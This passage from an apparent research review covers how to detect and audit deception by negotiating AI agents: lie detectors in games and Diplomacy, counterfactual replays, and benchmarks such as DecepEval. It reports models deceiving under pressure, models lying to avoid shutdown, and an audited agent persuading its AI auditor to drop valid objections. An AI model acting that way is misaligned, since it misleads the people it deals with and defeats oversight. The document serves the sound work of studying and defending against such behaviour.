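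In a zero-sum game, the defensive policy is minimax, choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Alon and colleagues tested this in their row-and-column game, in which a bluffing row player lost 2 points a round to an opponent that saw through the bluff. The payoffs stayed hidden until the end, so the row player could not use the check on reward. The frequency test was enough to raise the alarm, because the kind of opponent the row player expected would have been highly predictable. The row player then switched to the row a truthful player would choose. After that, the opponent could do no better than a draw, and both players earned zero per round.

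The results in the ultimatum game were more mixed. With δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and make some more generous. It eventually set off the alarm by repeating itself too often. With δ = 0.3, the sender that aimed to keep at least 0.1 set off the alarm sooner, and the ratio was still lower than without the defence.

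A smaller gap doesn't necessarily leave the victim better off. Suppose the sender would earn 8 and the receiver 3 without the defence, but the alarm ends the game early, when the sender has earned 3 and the receiver 2. The ratio of their earnings falls by 44%, but the receiver loses a third of its income. Alon and colleagues found something similar when they tried 25 combinations of δ and ω. Some combinations cut the receiver's reward by more than half compared with having no defence. Depending on the settings, a receiver facing a deceptive sender earned between almost nothing and almost 0.5 per round.

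The sender that wanted to keep at least half the money dealt with the receiver only when the settings were lenient. This makes sense because a sender that convincingly imitates random offers gives away about half the money on average, so this sender would gain nothing. Alon and colleagues count its withdrawal as successful deterrence, but it also leaves the receiver with no income.

The defence can also harm honest partners. Taken literally, the check on reward with ω = 0.3 accepts only the middle 40% of totals, so a truly random sender would fail a single late check about 60% of the time. The check repeats each round, and the receiver never reconsiders a type that has failed once. In the simulations, strict settings led the receiver to reject random senders and refuse their offers, which gained it nothing because a random sender doesn't respond to refusals. No combination of settings worked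 best against all the senders.

An alarm means only that the partner's behavior doesn't match any type the victim knows. Alon and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the partner reasons at an unfamiliar depth, but they acknowledge that the victim may have a poor model of an honest partner or the partner may have made a mistake. They suggest replacing the yes-or-no result with a measure of how well each type fits the partner's behavior. A negotiating agent would also be sensible to respond to a first alarm with something milder than permanent refusal, such as asking for proof or involving a person.

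The deceiver in these simulations knew exactly how the detector worked and planned around it. The reduction in its advantage is more impressive because the defence doesn't rely on secrecy. But the game had only 11 possible offers and three known types. Alon and colleagues propose applying a similar check to the output of language models but have not tested it. This would require a good description of what honest negotiators typically say.

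### Offers that are too good to be true

The second detector doesn't need a long history with a partner. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines individual proposals in Diplomacy, where players often ask for help with a move and promise something in return. The paper's system, CTRL-D, translates a message into the moves it proposes for each player, then uses CICERO's value function, which estimates how well each player will do after a given set of moves.

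Suppose Germany asks France to move its army from Burgundy to Belgium and promises to support the move. France had planned to stay in Burgundy. Germany could keep its promise, or it could attack Burgundy once the French army has left. These are invented values for each country's prospects:

| France's move | Germany's move | Value to France | Value to Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to Belgium | Supports France | 30 | 20 |
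| Stays in Burgundy | Supports France | 22 | 17 |
| Goes to Belgium | Attacks Burgundy | 12 | 28 |
| Stays in Burgundy | Attacks Burgundy | 20 | 18 |

CTRL-D calculates three numbers. In the formulas, player j makes a proposal to player i. A hat marks a move in the proposal, so â_i is what j wants i to do and â_j is what j promises to do. Without a hat, a_i is what i would otherwise do and a_j is what j might do instead of keeping the promise.

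- **Bait** = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(a_i, â_j). This is what France gains by accepting if Germany keeps its word: 30 − 22 = 8.
- **Switch** = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j). This is what France loses if it accepts and Germany betrays it: 30 − 12 = 18.
- **Edge** = u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j). This is what a treacherous Germany gains from France's acceptance: 28 − 18 = 10.

All three are positive, so the offer is attractive, dangerous to accept and profitable to break. CTRL-D combines these numbers with a numerical summary of the message's wording, produced by a small language model called BERT. It then passes everything to a neural network trained to separate lies from honest messages, so the numbers have no fixed threshold.

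Bait, Switch and Edge measure Germany's opportunity to profit from a lie. They depend on the position and the possible moves, not on what Germany has decided to do, so they would be the same if Germany intended to keep its promise. Any evidence of its intention would have to come from the wording.

### How many lies did CTRL-D catch?

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested CTRL-D on messages from 12 games between people, who had marked which of their own messages contained lies. The players marked 842 of the 17,289 messages, or about 5%. The test set had 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies. CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, and 19 of these were lies. Its precision (the share of flagged messages that were lies) was 0.95, but its recall (the share of lies it flagged) was 0.238.

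The comparison systems had much lower precision. Two of them used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. The "direct" version used the message, the positions on the board and CICERO's prediction of the sender's moves to classify the message as deceptive or not. The "alignment" version flagged a message if at least half of the predicted moves conflicted with it. The third was an older neural network trained on the text and the balance of power between the players.

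| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| CTRL-D with corrected translations | 0.960 | 0.300 |
| Llama, direct | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama, alignment | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Older network | 0.263 | 0.171 |

(The paper's text gives the older network's precision as 0.104 instead.)

The direct version had a recall of 0.551, but it flagged 45.5% of all messages. Flagging that many at random would have caught about 45.5% of the lies, with a precision of 0.08. The model often misunderstood the game, for example by mistaking an order to stay put for an attack on Germany. A larger, newer language model might do considerably better, so these results don't show that language models in general are poor lie detectors.

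It is also unclear how much Bait, Switch and Edge contribute to CTRL-D's success, because the paper reports no comparison with the same classifier trained only on the wording of the messages.

CTRL-D caught 19 lies and missed 61. Of the missed lies, 41 contained no proposal that the system could translate into moves, so it couldn't calculate the three numbers for them. Lies that don't involve deceptive moves include feigned friendship, false excuses and claims not to have a plan yet. The other 20 did contain proposals. When the researchers corrected translation errors by hand, CTRL-D caught 24 lies, which raised recall to 0.300. If all the lies it originally caught also contained proposals, it caught about half of the lies it was equipped to assess, and about 60% after the corrections.

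CTRL-D's one false alarm was a message from Germany to Russia. Germany suggested a move and promised not to interfere if Russia kept a fleet where it was. CTRL-D correctly detected that Germany could make a short-term gain by betraying Russia, but Germany kept its promise.

Wongkamjan and colleagues wanted the system to prompt players to reconsider suspicious offers, and describe their goal as maximising recall. By that standard, the result is disappointing, since the system would warn a player about fewer than one lie in four. They argue that the high precision is still useful because players can trust the warnings. *PU-Lie* (2025), which presents another detector for the same games, gives more weight to finding lies, on the grounds that one missed lie can seriously affect a player's decisions.

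The researchers also tried CTRL-D on a much larger collection from Meta, with 40,000 games and 13 million messages from people and CICERO. It flagged 1.4% of the messages they sampled, and human reviewers judged 72.7% of its flags to be correct. The alignment version of Llama flagged 6.6%, and the reviewers judged 28.2% of those flags to be correct. Nobody had marked the lies in these games, so the reviewers compared what senders promised with the moves they then made.

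That comparison finds broken promises, some of which may have been sincere when made. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a deception detector should look for statements the speaker believes to be false, which is much harder to verify. The players' own labels in the smaller test are better evidence of what the speaker believed.

### What happens when lies are rare?

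CTRL-D's precision of 0.95 applies to a test set in which 8% of the messages were lies. If lies are rarer, there are fewer to catch and more honest messages that could cause false alarms. With recall r, a false-alarm rate f and a share p of messages that are lies,

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

In the test, r was 19/80 and f was 1/920. The table shows what these rates would mean for 100,000 messages.

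| Share of lies | Lies caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1,900 | 100 | 95% |
| 5% | 1,188 | 103 | 92% |
| 1% | 238 | 108 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 24 | 109 | 18% |

With the same detector, nearly a third of the warnings would be false at a lie rate of 1%, and more than four in five at 0.1%. At the lower rate, a marketplace that suspended every agent CTRL-D flagged would mostly suspend honest ones.

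Even these figures are uncertain because they rest on a single false alarm. The 95% confidence interval for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 920 runs from about 0.003% to 0.6%. Among 100,000 messages with a lie rate of 1%, that range gives about 3 to 600 false alarms and a precision between 28% and 99%. Researchers would need to test many thousands of honest messages to measure the false-alarm rate properly.

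The results from Meta's games suggest that the true figure may be towards the lower end. If 5% of those messages were lies, as in the smaller collection, CTRL-D caught about 20% of the lies, and its false-alarm rate was about 0.4%, nearly four times as high as in the first test. At those rates, if only 1% of messages were lies, about a third of its warnings would be correct.

False alarms would matter much less among agents that lie often. In Ying and colleagues' bidding debates, for example, at least a third of turns contained a false claim. A detector with CTRL-D's error rates would almost always be right when it flagged a turn in these debates, and its main weakness would be missing three quarters of the lies. However, those error rates come from people playing Diplomacy and may not carry over to AI bidders.

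### Can these methods protect AI negotiators?

Neither detector has been properly tested on language-model agents bargaining with each other, and CTRL-D would need some changes before such a test. Everyone can see a Diplomacy board, so a third party can estimate what each player would gain from a betrayal. In the lamp negotiation, a third party doesn't know either side's limit. The seller's claim that another customer is waiting also doesn't propose any action, so it resembles the 41 lies that CTRL-D couldn't score.

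Several studies from 2026 examine deception between AI negotiators, but they give the detector more information than messages and moves. In *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), language models negotiated over a used car with a failing transmission. The seller knew about the fault and had been told to hide it. A small language model read the seller's private reasoning as well as its messages, and warned the buyer whenever it found concealment. An outside observer would rarely have access to that reasoning, but the experiment gives evidence of how a victim responds to a warning.

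In one pairing, the buyer walked away from about 8% of negotiations without the monitor and 41% with it. Other buyers responded less to the warnings. The smallest model still bought the car more than half the time when it faced a much larger one, and many of the deals made after warnings were well above a fair price. The car's market value was around $11,000 to $12,500, and a new transmission would cost about $6,000. A suspicious buyer therefore still has to estimate how much the hidden fault lowers the car's value and insist on a much lower price, or leave.

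Coffey and colleagues checked 60 of the monitor's warnings and judged 50 of them correct, a precision of 83.3%. They didn't check the messages it had passed as honest, so its recall is unknown. The precision is also hard to apply to other markets, because every seller had a fault to hide. In a market where most cars are sound, a much larger share of the monitor's warnings could be false alarms, and buyers who walked away because of them would miss good deals.

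A detector doesn't need to see an agent's reasoning if it can check the agent's claims against a record. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a benchmark in which an AI customer deals with a company's AI agent about matters such as refunds. The customer can look up the company's policy and its own case record, and is more likely to do so when it trusts the agent less. The detection rate is the share of the agent's lies that the customer catches, or recall.

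The benchmark has 64 cases in which the customer is entitled to what it wants and 48 in which the agent is right to refuse. Without the second group, a customer or judge that treated every refusal as a lie would appear to detect lies very well. Looking up the policy is a good defence against an invented refund rule, but a buyer can't check a seller's claim about its lowest acceptable price that way, because no public record contains that price.

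*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) reports an experiment on deception about private prices, in which pairs of agents bargained over groceries. In some versions, one agent knew both sides' price limits and the other knew only its own. A language model with access to both limits rated the informed agents' honesty at about 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. In one negotiation, a seller whose limit was $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting, with credulity scores between 2.25 and 2.69, where 2 means evaluating claims critically.

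Although they were misled, uninformed buyers got 58% to 70% of the available surplus on average, depending on the model. A defence that relies on disappointing rewards to detect manipulation can therefore miss it. A buyer that expected an even split would not have been disappointed, and if it used the ℵ-mechanism, the unexpectedly good deal could even have set off its reward check.

Counting false statements can miss this kind of deception too. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) gives an example in which two countries negotiate over a river. Country A cares most about irrigation but leads country B to think that hydropower is its main concern. The conversation scored only 0.2 on a measure based on counting falsehoods and 0.35 on a general rating of deceptiveness, because A phrased its messages cautiously and never openly contradicted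 itself. It scored 0.72 on a measure of how far B's beliefs had moved from the truth. That last measure requires knowing A's real priorities, so it is useful for experiments but not for a buyer who is trying to discover the other side's priorities.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) includes 3,477 deceptive and 3,477 honest messages from language models bargaining over an item whose condition only the seller knows. The dataset was built for probes that read a model's internal activity, but it is also suitable for testing detectors that see only the conversation. Because half of the messages are deceptive, more than 99% of those flagged by a detector with CTRL-D's error rates would be lies, compared with only 69% in a market where 1% of messages were lies.

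## How can an auditor test whether an agent meant to mislead?

An auditor with access to an agent can run it again, which a trading partner or a marketplace usually can't do. In the three-item negotiation, for example, agent S claims that item C is its favourite although C is worthless to it. S may have made the claim by mistake, out of habit, or because it predicted that doing so would win a better deal. The transcript could look the same in all three cases, but S's response to a small change in its circumstances would differ between them. In a counterfactual replay, the auditor restarts the negotiation from a saved point, changes one factor, and compares what S does.

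Reading the transcript is a poor way to find out what caused an agent's behavior. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that on one benchmark of failed runs, the best attempts to identify the step that caused the failure were right only about 14% of the time.

### Saving and restarting a conversation

A replay has four steps:

1. The auditor saves everything the agent could draw on just before the suspect message, including its instructions, private information, notes and the conversation so far.
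2. The auditor restarts from there many times without changing anything, and counts how often the agent makes the false claim.
3. The auditor restarts many more times with one factor changed.
4. The auditor compares the two rates.

The auditor needs more than one restart of each kind, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. The baseline also can't be the original conversation, which the auditor picked because it contained a false claim. In *Propensity Inference*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) warn about a similar error. Researchers often adjust a scenario until a model misbehaves, then remove one feature and find less misbehaviour. Some of that decrease would have happened even if they had removed nothing, because they stopped adjusting at an unusually bad result.

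Even an irrelevant edit to a scenario can affect the agent. When Järviniemi and colleagues added irrelevant material to their scenarios, Anthropic's models misbehaved more and Meta's misbehaved less. An auditor therefore needs a placebo, an irrelevant edit to compare with the real one. If the real edit is a sentence telling S that its partner can see its values, the placebo could be an equally long sentence about the partner's office hours. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use a placebo to score proposed repairs to failed runs. They replace one of the agent's actions, let the agent continue from there five times, and measure the success rate. They then subtract the success rate of five other continuations, in which the agent repeats its original action. The difference excludes any success the agent would have had just from a second attempt.

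It is easy to miss part of the state when saving it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. They restored each state five times and let a fixed script continue. The five copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files left out the position of the random number generator. Once that was restored too, all 24 states matched the original run. An auditor should therefore compare restored copies with the original run as well as with each other.

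Exact replay may be impossible for a model on a provider's servers, where answers can vary even at settings meant to remove randomness. The auditor then has to compare how often a behavior occurs over many runs. An auditor with more control over the model can hold the randomness fixed. A language model can choose each word by adding random numbers to the scores of the possible words and taking the highest. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a method that saves these numbers and reuses them after the prompt is edited, so that any difference comes from the edit. This comes closer to showing what would have happened in one particular conversation. However, the two versions soon contain different sentences, and the numbers saved for the tenth word, for example, then apply to a different choice.

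The auditor also has to decide where to restart. In Shah's example, a support agent reads a message with hidden instructions, decides to give a refund, and then issues it. Issuing the refund only carries out the earlier decision. But restarting from an early step redoes every random choice after it, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah's rule is to look for the latest step at which a restart still significantly changes the outcome. If S nearly always lies when restarted from its third message but only sometimes when restarted from its first, it was already committed to the lie by the third.

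### Five changes to the bargaining agent

The following audit of S and its results are invented. As before, S values A at 6, B at 4 and C at 0. It expects the lie to work on its partner P 70% of the time and to earn 7 on average, while it expects asking only for A to earn 6.

| Change | Runs in which S falsely calls C its favourite |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| S values B at 0 and C at 4 | 5% |
| P can see S's values | 20% |
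| P decides without reading S's messages | 25% |
| B is worth 2 to S instead of 4 | 15% |
| The opponent model ignores what S says about its values | 20% |

(S doesn't lie in every unchanged run because the language model that drafts its messages doesn't always come up with the lie.)

An auditor can swap the values of B and C to test whether S's claim depends on its private facts. If S is lying to get a better deal, it should now pretend to want B. If it still calls C its favourite, it is probably repeating a phrase from its training. The auditor could test the informed agents in Casey and colleagues' death-room game similarly, by withholding the private message and checking how often they still steer others to the same room.

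If P can see S's values, the lie can't mislead P. The chance that P accepts the one-sided division should then fall to about 40%, the same as for an honest request, so S does better by asking for A. The auditor has to tell S what P can see, because S acts on what it thinks P knows. The 20% of runs in which S still makes the claim suggest that habit or error also causes some of these claims.

The next change makes P judge only the proposed division, and S knows this. It resembles the intention test, which fixes the outcome in advance. It also fits the definition that Sahbane and colleagues adopt, in which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If S then makes fewer false claims, that is good evidence that it was making them to influence P. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence of innocence, since S also loses nothing by telling a lie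 that has no effect.

Changing the payoff can give an especially precise test. If B is worth 2 to S, the lie earns 8 when it works, or 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 on average, which is less than the 6 from asking for A. If B is worth 3, the lie earns 6.3 on average, which is more than 6. An agent that stops lying when B's value drops from 3 to 2 is very likely weighing the gain, because a habit would be unlikely to end at that point.

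S could respond to all four of these changes without simulating anything. An agent trained on thousands of negotiations might have learned to feign interest only when its partner can't see its values and there is enough to gain. Only the fifth change tests whether S lied because of its simulation. The auditor replaces S's opponent model with one that predicts the same reply to a proposed division whatever S says about its values. If the new model predicts a 55% chance of acceptance for A and B, that request is worth 5.5 to S with or without the lie, so S should ask for A instead. An agent that lied from habit would behave as before.

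Cutting the number of rollouts is a gentler version of this test, but its results are easy to misread. Suppose the lie is always among S's candidates, and S estimates each request for A and B from a few simulated replies, choosing at random between ties. These are the calculated rates of lying:

| Simulated replies per candidate | Lie works 70% of the time | Lie works 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
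| 1 | 56% | 40% |
| 100 | 98% | 2% |

With only one rollout (a single simulated reply), S often lies by chance, even when lying is a bad idea. More rollouts make it lie more often when lying benefits it and less often when it doesn't. An auditor who expects fewer rollouts to always reduce lying could therefore wrongly conclude that simulation wasn't responsible.

An auditor could replace the opponent model in S. Liu and colleagues' bargaining agent because it is a separate component. Few published systems are as easy to take apart. When one language model does everything, the auditor has to intervene in its written reasoning or internal activity.

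### How many restarts are enough?

The number of restarts depends mostly on the size of the difference. A common formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number needed in each version:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 gives the auditor at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a fall from 60% to 20%, the numerator is about 3.57 and the denominator is 0.16, so the auditor needs about 23 restarts per version. To distinguish 10% from 5%, the auditor needs about 435 per version.

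If none of the five changes has any effect and the tests are independent, an auditor who tests each change at the 5% level has up to a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing each at the 1% level keeps that chance below 5%, but raises the numbers to 34 and 647.

These restarts all come from one saved conversation. If S lies in 60% of them, the auditor learns a lot about that negotiation but little about how often S lies to other partners. To make a general claim, the auditor needs saved points from many negotiations.

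### What have paired tests found?

*DecepEval*, a benchmark published in October 2026, applies the same idea on a large scale. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, wrote 1,532 tasks in two versions each. The neutral version has routine instructions, while the other adds something that might encourage deception. The facts, files and tools stay the same. The researchers used four kinds of inducement:

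- **Pressure:** an editor warns that missing a deadline means failure and possible replacement.
- **Incentive:** the agent stands to gain a reward or a higher ranking.
- **Opportunity:** the system checks only that the attachments are there and trusts the agent's account of its review.
- **Conflict:** a department wants the evidence assessed but also wants its original conclusion kept.

In these tasks, agents report the results of using tools, write code that has to pass tests, and keep accurate records over a long process. For instance, an agent might learn that a file doesn't exist and then have to report whether it downloaded the file. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which each model was deceptive, first in the neutral version and then with an inducement.

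| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long process |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19.1 → 78.4 | 7.2 → 43.5 | 50.5 → 98.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 23.8 → 80.6 | 4.3 → 21.9 | 21.7 → 99.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.5 → 45.5 | 11.1 → 27.3 | 5.5 → 84.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2 → 36.8 | 1.6 → 31.7 | 1.5 → 47.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.1 → 66.6 | 13.2 → 28.0 | 54.7 → 97.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.1 → 36.2 | 22.2 → 68.1 | 53.1 → 78.6 |
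| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3 → 36.0 | 20.4 → 64.4 | 58.3 → 83.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0 → 54.8 | 4.9 → 40.1 | 3.1 → 99.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.9 → 27.1 | 2.2 → 10.7 | 33.1 → 94.0 |

The deception rate rose in all 27 comparisons when the researchers added an inducement, by an average of about 42 percentage points. A low rate in the neutral version did not guarantee a low rate with the inducement. Grok deceived in only 3.1% of the neutral long tasks, the second-lowest rate, but had the highest rate once the inducement was added.

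The pairing helps to separate deception from incompetence. A model that misreports a missing file because it misread the error message should do so about equally often in both versions. But some inducements, such as telling the model to preserve a conclusion that the evidence contradicts, come close to an instruction to mislead. Claude Fable 5, the language model that judged the answers, also received the task information, so it may have been more inclined to judge an answer deceptive when that information included an inducement. It agreed with volunteers' combined judgments in 97 of 100 sampled cases, which makes a large bias of this kind less likely if the volunteers couldn't see the inducement.

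Claude Opus 5 was deceptive in 58.7% of tool-use tasks with an incentive alone, but in only 19.3% when the researchers added pressure, conflict and opportunity. Its refusal rate rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. An auditor who combines several inducements may therefore find less deception than one who changes a single factor.

*DecepEval* varies the opportunity and the reasons to deceive, but doesn't test whether the agent expected the deception to work. Järviniemi and colleagues included this among 12 factors that they varied independently in 11 scenarios, such as one in which an AI assistant could hide a message recommending that a company stop using it. Across 628,653 responses from 23 models, giving the model a goal, or creating a conflict between its values and people's, had some of the largest effects. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything had only a small effect.

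Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences. If an agent chose its actions by simulating the results, its choices should depend heavily on whether the actions would work, so the finding counts against simulation as the usual explanation, at least in these scenarios. But the evidence is fairly weak, because the scenarios often only hinted at whether the action would work, and the researchers didn't check that the models had understood this. Much of the behaviour also wasn't deception, and no other agent was bargaining with the model.

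An auditor can also use replays to expose a lie without changing the agent's circumstances, by asking different questions in separate copies of one conversation. In *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026), a model secretly picks an object from a short list and answers a few questions about it. The researchers then copy the conversation. In one copy they ask whether the object is an apple, in another whether it is a banana, and so on through the list. A truthful model would say yes in exactly one copy, so the researchers count a model as deceptive if it says no in all of them.

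None of the three models denied every object when the instructions contained only the rules of the game. When the instructions said that a player identified this way would lose and be shut down, Qwen-3-235B denied every object in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o never did. A model that denied every object could also have switched to another object in some of the copies, which would break the rules but could make its answers true of the new choice. The researchers could have distinguished lying from switching objects because the models had to write down their chosen object at every turn, but their deception rate uses only the yes-or-no answers.

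An auditor could use the same technique on S by asking separate copies whether A, B or C is its favourite. If S named different favourites depending on the question, at least one of its answers would be false.

### Questioning a simulator

These tests change something for the suspect agent and record what it does. An auditor may also want to know how the other agents would have behaved if it had acted differently. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, built a system called AXIS, in which a language model investigates such questions with a simulator. It can make four kinds of query:

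- **WHATIF** makes an agent take a different action from a chosen moment.
- **REMOVE** takes an agent out of the scene.
- **ADD** puts in a new agent with its own goal.
- **WHAT** asks for an agent's position or action at a given time.

After each query, the simulator runs the scene forward, the other agents react, and the language model writes a provisional explanation. This repeats for up to ten rounds, though the models usually stopped earlier, after about five on average. In one driving scene, a user asks why a car moved to the left lane. When one model queried the simulator, the car stayed in its lane both when a second car didn't cut in and when the second car wasn't there. The model's explanation was that the first car had moved to avoid the second.

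Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on 10 driving scenes, with five language models writing the explanations. Claude 3.5, which wrote none of them, compared them with an expert's and rated their correctness from 1 to 5. Access to the simulator raised the average rating for every model, for example from 3.59 to 4.23 for o4-mini. Explanations from four of the five models also helped Claude predict where a car was going. GPT-4.1's explanations raised Claude's accuracy from 59% to 73%, but both figures have a standard error of at least 10 points, so this gain could be due to chance.

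The comparison also gave AXIS an advantage. For each question, the researchers reported the explanation from the round that scored best on preference and correctness, while a model without the simulator had only one attempt. So some of the improvement in correctness probably comes from picking the best of several explanations.

In the three-item negotiation, an AXIS-style auditor could simulate what P would have done if S had left out the claim about C. The result would show whether the lie changed what P did, but not whether S meant it to. Its accuracy would also depend on how well the simulator reproduces P. Gyevnár and colleagues could use the cars' own driving policies, but an auditor of a real negotiation might have only an approximation of another company's agent.

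### What can behaviour rule out?

An auditor can't replay every situation, so some conclusions have to be predictions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove limits on how well past behaviour can support such predictions. They assume that the agent has a model of the world, knows the effects of its actions in the situations where it has been observed, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward under its model. The auditor sees the agent's actions and rewards but not its model.

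In a medical example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI system has learned how well two treatments work for ordinary patients. Doctors want to use it for patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two models fit everything the system has seen. In one, the first treatment would succeed in 20% of the new patients and the second in 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The system would choose opposite treatments depending on which model it had learned, and its past behaviour can't reveal which.

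In some cases, an auditor can still rule out an action. For two actions and a reward that is either 0 or 1, the condition reduces to

P(z and success | honest) + P(z and failure | lie) − 1 > 0

Here z is the condition the auditor wants to impose, such as P being able to see S's values. The first probability comes from past negotiations in which S was honest, and the second from those in which it lied. Suppose z held in 80% of each group, and under z honesty succeeded 95% of the time and lies failed 90% of the time. The sum is 0.76 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.48, so the auditor can rule out lying. If z held in only 40% of each group, the sum is 0.38 + 0.36 − 1 = −0.26, and lying remains possible.

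The condition can never hold if z was present in half of the negotiations or fewer, because the data don't show what would have happened in the others if P had known S's values. S might think those partners would have believed the lie even with that knowledge. Experiments that impose z can remove this uncertainty. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observing a well-informed agent in several altered environments narrows the range of possible behaviour.

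If the agent learns that something has changed but nobody specifies how, the auditor can't rule out any action, however much data there is. Looser assumptions, such as that the agent only roughly maximises its reward, also widen the bounds.

Behaviour can sometimes reveal roughly how much harm an agent expects to cause. Suppose P gets a good deal in 80% of negotiations when S is honest and 50% when S lies. An agent with accurate beliefs must then think that in 30% to 50% of negotiations, P would get a good deal if S were honest but not if S lied. But Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of observation can reveal some other beliefs, such as whether an agent thinks it would have treated someone the same way had that person belonged to a different group.

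### Unrealistic replays and persuadable auditors

A replay can create a situation that would never occur. If the auditor deletes S's claim about C from the conversation but leaves P's note that S prizes C, the conversation no longer matches the rest of the saved state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the result then doesn't measure the full effect of the deleted event. The auditor should restart from before the claim or change both records. Agents that recognise a test may also behave differently than in real use.

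When the auditor is an AI system, the agent under investigation may persuade it to change its verdict. The Strange Loop Canon blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment with 150 borderline cases. In one type of case, an agent tried to certify an AI model for release although the model did poorly for some small-business customers. An AI auditor gave a private verdict, the agent usually had a chance to respond, and the auditor then gave a final verdict.

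The auditor wrongly approved none of the 25 cases in which the agent couldn't respond. When the agent could respond, the auditor dropped a correct objection in 12% of cases, although the agent had offered no new evidence. It typically noted the missing evidence as a caveat and approved the decision. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and rely on evidence reduced this to 4%. With only 25 cases in the group without responses, an auditor with a true error rate of 12% would still have about a 4% chance of making no mistakes.

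The remaining failures all occurred in decisions about releasing models, especially when the agent could read the auditor's full reasoning and so knew which objection to address. One remedy is to hide that reasoning from the agent. The post also suggests that an auditor who objects to missing evidence should change its verdict only if the evidence appears or the auditor explains why it is no longer needed. This rule could be too strict, because a good argument can sometimes justify a new verdict without new facts.

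Replays are less exposed to persuasion when a program scores the results. Canale and Soulis use a program instead of an AI judge to compare the final records with the correct ones. In the audit of S, a program could check a plain statement such as "C is my favourite" against S's values. A vaguer message, such as "it would hurt to lose C", needs a judge. That judge should see the message and S's values, but not S's explanation or which version of the test produced the message.

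## What do simulation logs, written reasoning and activations reveal?

A replay shows how an agent's behaviour depends on its circumstances, but an auditor may also be able to look for the simulation itself. The difficulty depends on where the four-step loop runs. If it runs in program code, the program can save every predicted reply. If it runs in the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers, an auditor can read that reasoning, but it may leave out something that influenced the answer. If it runs inside a trained network, the activations are only numbers, which researchers have to interpret.

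### What would a search program's log contain?

Liu and colleagues' price-bargaining agent is the easiest kind to inspect. Judging by their published prompts and algorithm, a full log of one turn would contain the candidate messages and the strategies behind them, the opponent model's summary of the buyer and predictions of the buyer's replies, and a score for each candidate.

Here is an invented log for the lamp seller, whose cost is 40 dollars and who has no other customers.

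| Candidate message | Predicted reply | Simulated price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You can have it for 60." | Offers 50, then compromises | 55 | 15 |
| "It cost me 58, so I can't go below 62." | Asks for a receipt, then compromises | 57 | 17 |
| "Someone else is coming for it at five. It's yours for 65." | Accepts so as not to lose the lamp | 65 | 25 |

The program sends the third message. An auditor can see that it is false by comparing it with the seller's private information. The predicted reply also suggests why the message scored so well, but the message differs from the others in both its price and its claim. To separate the effects of the two, the auditor can run the simulation again with a request for 65 dollars and no mention of another customer. Suppose the simulated buyer then bargains the price down to 54. The false claim would then have raised the agent's predicted price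 by 11 dollars, and without it the agent would have scored the message at 14 and sent a different one. As in a replay, the auditor should repeat both simulations several times, but this takes much less work than rerunning the whole interaction.

Logs from many turns can also show whether the scoring favours false messages. Suppose the model drafts five candidates each turn and exactly one of them is false. A program that chose at random would send a false message in about 20 turns out of 100. If it sends one in 60 of those turns, the scoring is favouring false messages. An auditor who saw only the sent messages couldn't tell whether the model often drafts false messages or the program favours the few it drafts. A developer could filter the drafts in the first case and change the scoring in the second.

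Some of the prompts make a log harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues tell the opponent model to be optimistic when it is unsure, so a simulated buyer may fall for a lie even if no past behaviour suggests that the real buyer would. The agent still chose the lie because it predicted success, but the prediction is weak evidence that the lie would work on the real buyer.

They also ask the opponent model to summarise the buyer's behaviour but not its beliefs, so the simulated buyer could accept 65 dollars without the log recording whether it believed the other customer existed. An auditor could find out by copying the simulation at that point and asking the simulated buyer whether anyone else wants the lamp.

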